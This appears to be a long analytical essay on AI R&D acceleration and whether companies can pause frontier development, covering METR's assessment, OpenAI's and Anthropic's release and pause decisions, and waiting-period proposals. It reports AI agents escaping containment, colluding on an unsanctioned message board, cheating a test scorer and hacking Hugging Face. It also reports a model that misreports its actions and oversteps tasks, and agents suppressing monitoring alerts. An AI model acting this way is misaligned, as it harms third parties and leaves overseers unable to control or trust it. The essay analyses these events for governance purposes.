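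METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Readers cannot check that guess because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models, but still considers the central finding significant.

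Whether anyone could have decided on the acceleration depends partly on whether it came as a single step or a steeper slope. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concedes that, from public models alone, one can argue that Mythos was a single step up and nothing else changed. In that case, much of the speed-up came from one large model that managers approved at a known time. Results from internal models rule out a single step with no other change. But dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. There are too few models to tell how much of the acceleration came from the step and how much from the slope.

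### How a doubling becomes a forecast

If overall progress doubles, the work of researchers must have changed much more, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because companies use more computing power and find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total rises from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, better methods must now contribute three. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra says that methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before.

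Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

*progress in methods ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)*

With no extra computing power, a two- to threefold gain in methods requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labour. Cotra estimates about tenfold, though she calls this figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold, but programmers have badly misjudged their own speed before, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

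The AI Futures Project used the same evidence to forecast a date in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026). It calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All the forecasters now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By this they meant roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. They put the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

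| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Project's full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent improvement in models' research judgement continues at the same rate | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated continue their trend | Late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of their own speed-up continue to grow exponentially | Mid-2028 |

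These methods are not independent, and the earliest date depends most on METR's estimate. Three months earlier, even the forecasters' most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Such a surprise could mean that the model was wrong or that the new measurement is too high. Keeping only the runs that match the measurement assumes that it is not too high. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned of possible errors, but thought it very unlikely that any would undermine their main conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

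### What the sceptics have measured

The sceptics' best evidence also comes from inside the companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff give to AI. An extrapolation from benchmarks implied that by September 2026 the best model would complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. Based on the internal figures, the actual task length at that success rate was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the extrapolation was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

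The models look much better at a lower standard of reliability. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They did well at monitoring training runs but failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models. A researcher could therefore rarely leave the agents' work unchecked. Naam's comparison may also miss the most important company, because Anthropic has published less of this kind of data and may be further ahead.

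METR's later results support some of his doubts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. Models continued to improve exponentially on work that a computer can check. But according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, was not surprised. Developers can reward a model for a program that passes its tests, but they may wait months to learn whether a research direction was good.

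These results are strong evidence against the idea that AI could soon run a laboratory alone, but weaker evidence against METR's estimate, because people can supply the judgement while AI does the rest. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR also found no shortage of computing power or data that would soon stop the acceleration. Anthropic removed the details of that analysis as well.

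### Looking for the moment to stop

Recursive self-improvement can involve different degrees of automation. At the lowest, a model suggests a line of code and a person accepts it. As automation increases, models write most of the code, then run experiments, then choose which experiments to run. At the highest, they direct the research, whether or not people are watching. In autumn 2026 the leading companies were between these extremes. At OpenAI, people still set priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. At Anthropic, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but researchers told METR they saw "signs of life". Mowshowitz thinks it useful to talk about a point of no return, but expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course.

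Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, with AI plausibly the cause. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but estimated that the pace had less than doubled. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report, in which the central estimate was just under two times and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators.

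METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the definition of dramatic acceleration. Cotra read METR's findings and thought the company already met it. The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so a gap of 0.03 is not meaningful. All three knew about the threshold and were looking for it, but they could not agree whether the company had passed it.

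Measurement also takes time. METR worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. If research had been moving twice as fast as before, the company would have made 22 weeks' worth of progress at the earlier speed in that time. The faster research goes, the more out of date each estimate will be by the time it is finished.

Of the four tests, the automation of research does worst on recognition. A few executives could knowingly halt it at their own company, but they can't tell from the speed of their research, at the time, that they have reached the point where they should. Quinn's self-torturer could see the number on his dial, but a company has no equally exact measure of its speed. It can date its actions much more precisely. It knows when it starts a pretraining run, when its researchers first use a new model, and when it lets a model launch a large experiment without approval. A waiting period that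 begins when training ends relies on a date of this kind. Any such rule will sometimes delay a harmless model and will miss gains that come from many small experiments, but people can tell at the time whether it applies.

The losses from refusing also grow with time, as they did for the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*. A company whose models do most of its research would lose far more by switching them off than one whose staff still write their own code.

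## OpenAI's release decisions and the July 2026 break-in

In 2019, OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 for nine months. It later held back GPT-4 for seven, and in September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Each time, a few people made the decision on a known date and gave their reasons. But in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers. The main model involved was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no release decision could have prevented the break-in.

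### GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose. The company published a paper and a version of the model about a twelfth of the full size. It withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to write misleading news stories and spam, and it called the decision an experiment. Jack Clark, the policy director, and Dario Amodei, the research director, defended the choice to reporters. Their evidence was mostly the quality of the text, and nobody had yet misused the model.

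OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November. By then, readers in a survey run with Cornell University researchers had given the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version, which was already public. OpenAI had also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text and found no strong evidence of misuse.

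By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own full-size version, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. This gave the public an equivalent after about 27 weeks instead of 38, so the surviving share of OpenAI's delay was 27/38, or roughly 0.7. The share was that high partly because the other groups chose not to publish.

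The decision may have had a longer effect on how OpenAI released its models. In 2020 the company offered GPT-3 only through its own servers, where it could cut off customers who misused the model. This also made GPT-3 easier to charge for.

### GPT-4, 2022 to 2023

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI launched it on 14 March 2023. OpenAI described its safety work between those dates in a system card, a document about a model's risks and tests. More than 50 outside experts looked for harmful behaviour. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether early versions of the model could copy themselves and gather resources without help, and found them ineffective at it. OpenAI then trained GPT-4 to refuse dangerous requests more often. By the company's own measure, the launched version was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests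 for forbidden content.

OpenAI also worried that the launch would push rivals to hurry and lower their safety standards. It asked expert forecasters what might reduce that risk. One of their suggestions was to wait another six months, but OpenAI went ahead with the launch in March.

By then OpenAI had already started the rush with a smaller decision, to release ChatGPT. Kevin Roose reported in the *New York Times* that in November 2022 OpenAI's leaders, afraid that a competitor would bring out a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready, told staff to prepare one quickly from an older model. OpenAI released ChatGPT thirteen days later, on 30 November, as a "research preview". Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, said in 2024 that the board had learned about it from Twitter. Within about two months ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users, and managers at Google had declared a "code red".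 Although OpenAI spent only about two weeks on this release, it did more to set off the race than the launch of GPT-4, which OpenAI spent seven months preparing.

GPT-4 had no single release date, because some people used it before its launch. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had been running on it since 7 February, though Microsoft didn't confirm this until 14 March. Microsoft also first denied, then acknowledged, that it had tested an early version on some users in India before a safety board it shared with OpenAI had reviewed the test.

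### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

By 2026 OpenAI had a written procedure for such choices, the *Preparedness Framework*. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. If a model's abilities reach the High level, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before deploying it. If they reach Critical, the safeguards must also cover the model's development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

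Astra was the first model to reach Critical. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra's hacking skills were at that level, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached Critical. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it that month as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards.

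GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) says that people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, and that OpenAI could have announced it at its developer conference on 29 September. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped the release, and the company confirmed it. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

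Jain said the model was less honest about what it had and had not done during a task, and more willing to go beyond the task, for instance by acting through outside services without asking permission. Each fault makes the other more dangerous, because a supervisor can correct a model that reports overstepping but may never find out if the model hides it. The model's main improvement, working well alone, added to the problem because people check less often on a model that can do so.

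OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). They were in a stronger position than the Thiokol engineers on the night before the Challenger launch, because they had test results comparing the new model with earlier ones and customers already had a good model to use in the meantime.

The shelving easily passes the first three of the four tests. OpenAI's leaders knew they were making a choice, only a few people made the decision, and their refusal shows that they were able to say no.

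### What the "no" changed

The refusal meant a short wait for the public. Customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra, as well as GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model from the same generation, whose prices appear in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. It scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026). If OpenAI would otherwise have released GPT-6.1 Astra in October, its customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for a better Astra.

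News outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled the model or delayed it. Gangwar thought OpenAI might still release it. Customers had little reason to care which was true once GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale.

The change of model probably mattered more than the wait. If GPT-6.2 Astra is more honest about its actions than GPT-6.1 Astra, the refusal spared users a model that would have misled them and gave OpenAI a strong reason to fix the fault. That benefit would last even though the delay was short. The new model is also highly capable. OpenAI rates it Critical for cybersecurity and High for the ability to improve AI systems, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

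It is less clear whether the refusal changed anything inside OpenAI. According to Ray, Jain said that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe during internal development as well as after release. But OpenAI's announcement was about release, and press accounts don't establish whether its staff stopped using GPT-6.1 Astra. A model unusually good at working alone would be valuable to a company automating its own research. Development of the Astra line cannot have stopped for long, since the next version was on sale 50 days after the announcement.

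Other decisions did slow development that summer and autumn. Jackson (2026) points out in the Transformer article *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI had recently paused work on some models over similar concerns. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

Jackson credits OpenAI for the shelving but argues that a private company should not decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. The company bears the losses from a delay, while other people bear much of the risk if it releases too soon. Its leaders may weigh these differently next time, and nobody outside the company could overrule them. An outside authority would still depend heavily on tests that the company's researchers run. It would also need power over more than releases, as the events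 of July had already shown.

### The break-in

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data for others to download. In the second week of July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left the isolated environment built to contain them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had not told them to do this and did not know about the attack while it was happening. It announced the break-in on 21 July and later published a technical report, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) summarises.

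OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that the first accounts had suggested one or two agents were involved, and that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

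The investigators read the agents' written reasoning to find out why they had joined in. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, the most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Within hours the agents had found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but they worried, mistakenly, that the scorer would fail them if it detected this. Some wanted the solutions to particular tasks or access to more computing resources. The agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. They attacked a company to get a good mark, unlike Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, which hides a long-term plan of its own.

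OpenAI disclosed in an August presentation that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. It had missed this for about two months, and Mowshowitz notes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that it found out only after the attack. Agents also got into some of OpenAI's own systems, and that continued after 13 July, the last day the investigators covered.

OpenAI limited the investigation by choosing the week and restricting the questions to how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. METR took no payment, and it states that, apart from the omissions marked in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. But the investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plans for repairing them. Their report is therefore strong evidence of what the agents did, but it contains little about why OpenAI failed to notice.

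According to OpenAI's technical report, the main model in the attack was an internal prototype "not intended for release". GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. In July, OpenAI had described the prototype as a "pre-release" model (Fortune, 2026). The difference matters because a research prototype may never face the release review that a model on its way to customers eventually will. The rule about safeguards during development would not have helped either, because it applies only to models rated Critical, and OpenAI had not yet given any model that rating.

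Earlier release decisions by other companies affected the defence. According to Fortune, Hugging Face first tried to fight the attack with Anthropic's models, but the models' safety rules blocked much of the work. Hugging Face then switched to a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download.

### The choices before it

OpenAI made a series of ordinary choices about research and testing, most of them for sensible reasons, and no one there decided to attack Hugging Face.

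| Choice | Ordinary reason for it |
|---|---|
| Train a prototype with no plan to release it | Developers learn a lot from models they never sell |
| Monitor the work that seemed riskiest, but not every run in which models used tools | Monitoring uses computing power that researchers want |
| Test hacking ability with reduced safeguards | A model that refuses to attack cannot show how well it attacks |
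| Use a published hacking test in which some tasks could not be solved as intended | A ready-made test saves work and allows comparison |
| Launch tens of thousands of test agents on 8 July | A larger run produces more data |

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's account of what it changed after the break-in, describes the second choice. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the third. The figure for 8 July comes from METR's report, which Willison (2026) quotes. The investigators estimated that agents could not complete 30 to 40% of the test's hacking targets in the intended way, so they could succeed at those only by cheating.

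The decision to reduce the safeguards comes closest to a go/no-go decision. Whoever approved it could have refused or insisted on stronger isolation first. But the test was meant to find out how dangerous the models were, which OpenAI has to know before it can apply its framework, so refusing would have looked like skipping a safety check. The shuttle's leak test was also a safety check that caused damage.

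Someone could easily have postponed the 8 July launch without any new authority, but whoever started the run would have needed to know of a reason to wait. The best reason was that agents had been communicating without permission since May. If monitoring had alerted someone to this, starting another large hacking test would have been a recognisable decision, in which they weighed that evidence against the schedule.

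### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports his claim that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint alleges that the company ignored obvious signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also says that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all of them.

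OpenAI answered that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. It pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

The allegation about ignored signs matters most for deciding whether anyone faced a go/no-go decision. If employees saw agents escaping and let the tests continue, at least one of the routine choices was a knowing decision to proceed. If the signs were only in logs that nobody read, the failure came earlier, when OpenAI decided what to monitor. OpenAI's account fits the second possibility better, but the company has an obvious interest in presenting it that way. A trial could reveal internal messages that settle the question.

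Bonta bases the case on two broad state laws, one covering unfair business practices and the other public nuisances, meaning conduct that endangers the public at large. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, accuses OpenAI of endangering people by "developing and testing" models without adequate safeguards. The accusation therefore covers the company's experiments as well as its products.

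Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI, though courts can count violations in other ways. His other requests could cost the company much more. He wants it to give up any profits from the practices he objects to, and he wants a judge to order it to change them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Such an order could turn some of OpenAI's routine testing choices into formal decisions that someone has to answer to the court for.

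OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day after Bonta sued.

### What slowed down after July

The break-in slowed OpenAI's research more visibly than the shelving did. Immediately afterwards, the company stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of experiments with Astra were waiting for more secure computers. OpenAI said its response to the break-in caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

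The company also introduced a rule for stopping experiments while they are running. Automated monitors watch the models as they work, and OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. The burden of proof therefore falls on the people who want to continue, unlike on the evening before the Challenger launch. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

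*Managing frontier AI risk* extends the same approach to a model's whole life. In 2019 OpenAI treated release as the main point at which to stop. It now describes separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and release, with models isolated during research and their behaviour closely monitored during internal deployment. But Boone reports that in early October the company disclosed that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts.

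On the four tests, the incident is almost the reverse of the shelving. It fails the first because, unless Bonta can show otherwise, nobody recognised the choice that mattered. It does only moderately well on the second, because small teams controlled each step but no one was responsible for the combination. At nearly every step, someone could realistically have said no with little disruption, perhaps a smaller test or a few weeks' wait for better isolation.

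The fourth test is harder to apply. OpenAI shut down the prototype but could not undo the break-in. It imposed the slowdown on itself and can decide when to lift it. Anthropic had also paused some training after incidents of its own. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, called the pauses a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and said that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

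## Anthropic's pause rule, training delay and waiting period

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models under conditions it set in advance, much as Compton and Oppenheimer had agreed in 1942 on a result that would end work on the atomic bomb. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026. By the end of November it had instead delayed its next training run by at least six weeks and adopted a short waiting period, while most of its research continued.

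### The 2023 rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The models of the time were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon, or if it showed an early ability to act on its own. Each level required safeguards against theft and misuse. If Anthropic's models were about to reach a level before the required safeguards were ready, the company would stop training stronger models until they were.

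Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as more chips, had grown fourfold. It aimed to design tests that would give a warning while the model still needed about six times as much effective computing power to reach the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided the warning would therefore face another test before reaching that level.

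Quinn recommended this kind of stopping point for his self-torturer, but Anthropic's board could change the policy. The company might also loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was close. In practice the rule affected safeguards more than training. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached level 3, so it applied the stricter protections and released the model the same day. It never announced that the rule had stopped a training run.

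### Why Anthropic changed it

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a third version of the policy. It separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do, and most of the old requirements for dangerous models became industry recommendations. Anthropic promised regular risk reports and public safety goals. It would still delay a model if it believed that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The delay would last until Anthropic had a strong argument that the risk was contained, or until it was no longer ahead.

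The company said that its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had done little to regulate AI for safety, and probably no company could meet the strongest security requirements, for protection against the best-funded state hackers, without government help. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that the company wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while competitors went ahead.

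The complaint about thresholds gained support that autumn, when Anthropic, METR and Cotra could not agree whether the company's research had crossed one they were all watching. Kaplan argues that if a company level with its rivals stops, another will build much the same model at much the same time. This argument is weaker for a company in the lead, and the new policy kept a delay for that case. But Anthropic then has to judge how far ahead it is without knowing what its rivals have not released.

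Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that promises that depend on other companies require a company to act on ambiguous evidence that involves game theory, which companies seldom do. A simple promise to stop is at least easier to carry out.

Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft of the new policy, told *Time* he was worried about a "frog-boiling" effect. Without sharp thresholds, the danger could rise slowly and never set off an alarm. In that case Anthropic would have replaced a go/no-go decision with many small steps.

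### Holding models back in 2026

Anthropic still restricted some models that year. In April it gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool. Staff had also reviewed an early version's alignment for 24 hours before the company allowed wide internal use. In June Anthropic argued that people should be able to slow or temporarily halt AI development if necessary (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

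Anthropic paused part of its training in the summer, after three incidents, disclosed in July, in which its models took unauthorised actions during hacking tests. The testers had deliberately turned off the models' usual safeguards against hacking, and in one case an outside company had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, the company disclosed on 1 September that it had stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It had also paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks while it made the isolated environments more secure and installed real-time monitoring.

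By September most of the reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still on hold pending staff review or better monitoring. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams had stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. Anthropic had previously argued that it would not immediately need to pause if it followed its own safeguards, according to Axios.

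### The measures of 30 November

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described several further limits in an essay, each applying to a different stage of a model's life cycle.

| What Anthropic held back | What could continue | When the limit ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model, planned for November | Other research and work on existing models | January at the earliest |
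| General release of new frontier models | Sale of models already released | When the filters that catch misuse are good enough |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | Limited internal use | After more testing and stronger monitoring |
| Use of each new model that advances the frontier in research on making future models more capable | Other uses, and research with older models | 14 days after training |

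News reports conflated some of these measures. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described the six weeks as a delay in releasing the latest model. The essay passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) instead applies them to pretraining the next model. During a release delay, staff could have used the finished model in research, but the next model doesn't exist yet.

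Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay. Anthropic wanted to improve the new model's alignment and make its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, harder to steal. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and security work indefinitely. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

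Anthropic had first sold shares to the public eleven days earlier. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement than the day before (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). One day's trading is poor evidence of what investors thought about the delay, but the delay clearly didn't deter them.

### How six weeks become three days

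The AI Futures Project put the training delay into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. That gives

*surviving share = 2/42 to 3/42 ≈ 5 to 7%*

By the same measure, about 70% of OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 remained. The share is much lower for Anthropic because it postponed one training run without stopping the research around it, so by January its researchers will have better methods to use in the run. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

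A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks training them further anyway. Another replied that if such a public claim were false, someone at the company would probably expose it. Amodei said the run had moved from November to January, so his account was misleading if the pause was only part of the normal cycle.

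Counting the days of delay also leaves out part of what the company wanted to gain. Thieves can take a model's weights as soon as training starts to produce them, so better security protects the whole run only if it is in place before training begins. If Anthropic's researchers use the six weeks to find a fault in how they align models, the benefit could last much longer than three days.

### What a waiting period does

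A waiting period applies at the point where a new model would start to speed up research. Amodei called it a "control rod", after the rods that absorb neutrons in a nuclear reactor to prevent a runaway chain reaction. He proposed that a law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, and said Anthropic would try 14 days as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the company's wait could lengthen over time.

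The rule needs a date on which the wait begins, which is hard to set if a company never quite finishes training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes applying the wait to checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. The developer would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of a checkpoint, then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the wait was over. Training could continue during the wait. If it had to stop, developers would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and better methods would accumulate unused, which could allow a sudden jump later.

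Anthropic's version blocks less because, during the 14 days, it rules out only research aimed at making future models more capable. Staff can still use the new model for safety research, so someone has to decide which projects count as safety research. Someone also has to decide whether a model advances the frontier in the first place.

Forecasters have estimated how much such waits would delay three stages of AI progress: a superhuman AI researcher, which the AI Futures Project expects in 2027; then AI that can do nearly all white-collar work; and then superintelligence. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

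| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | Lifland |
| Nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | Lifland |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days, for a wait of 60 days | Gould and Bostock |

Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so these findings are not independent. Lifland stresses that his figures are medians of wide distributions. For the longer waits, he generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

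### Why later milestones slip further

Gould and Bostock explain that research continues during a wait, using the best model the company is already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind. Each generation of models therefore gets slightly weaker help, arrives a little late, and is late to help build the next one. These delays add up, so a milestone several generations away slips further than a close one.

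A toy model shows the effect. It is only an illustration, far simpler than the forecasters' model. Let *x* stand for how useful AI models are to research, and suppose that *x* grows at a rate proportional to its own value *w* days earlier, because researchers have to use models that old:

*daily growth in x = r × (x as it was w days ago)*

If *x* grows exponentially at a rate λ, then

*λ = r·exp(−λw)*

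Suppose *x* would double every 120 days without a wait. Then *r* = ln 2/120, or about 0.0058 a day, and solving the equation gives these results.

| Wait | Doubling time | Delay after two doublings | Delay after four doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | None | None |
| 14 days | 129.3 days | 19 days | 37 days |
| 60 days | 156.5 days | 73 days | 146 days |

The 37 days in the last column match Gould and Bostock's estimate by coincidence, because the toy model doesn't estimate how many doublings separate today's models from superintelligence. But in the serious estimates too, the delay grows with the number of doublings, and each extra day of waiting adds less delay than the one before. In Gould and Bostock's figures, a 14-day wait produces 2.6 days of delay per day waited, and a 60-day wait produces 2.1.

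The toy model also explains what Amodei means by a control rod. The wait slows research by a larger percentage when research is speeding up most dangerously. If models improved so quickly that *x* doubled every 30 days, a 14-day wait would stretch the doubling time to about 39 days. It would still add about nine days per doubling, as before, but would now slow progress by 22% instead of 7%.

The model leaves out a great deal:

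- Some progress comes from people and from additional chips, neither of which has to wait for a new model.
- Real companies use new models in steps, so a single large model may matter more than the smooth curve suggests.
- Progress probably won't keep one doubling time all the way to superintelligence.
- Rivals may not wait.

The larger figures also depend on a contested assumption. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that the AI Futures Project assumes that more AI research will lead from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that matches experts in nearly every field. If gathering data in other fields is the slow part, the later milestones will take longer, and the speed of AI research will have less effect on when they arrive.

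### Amodei's case for slowing without stopping

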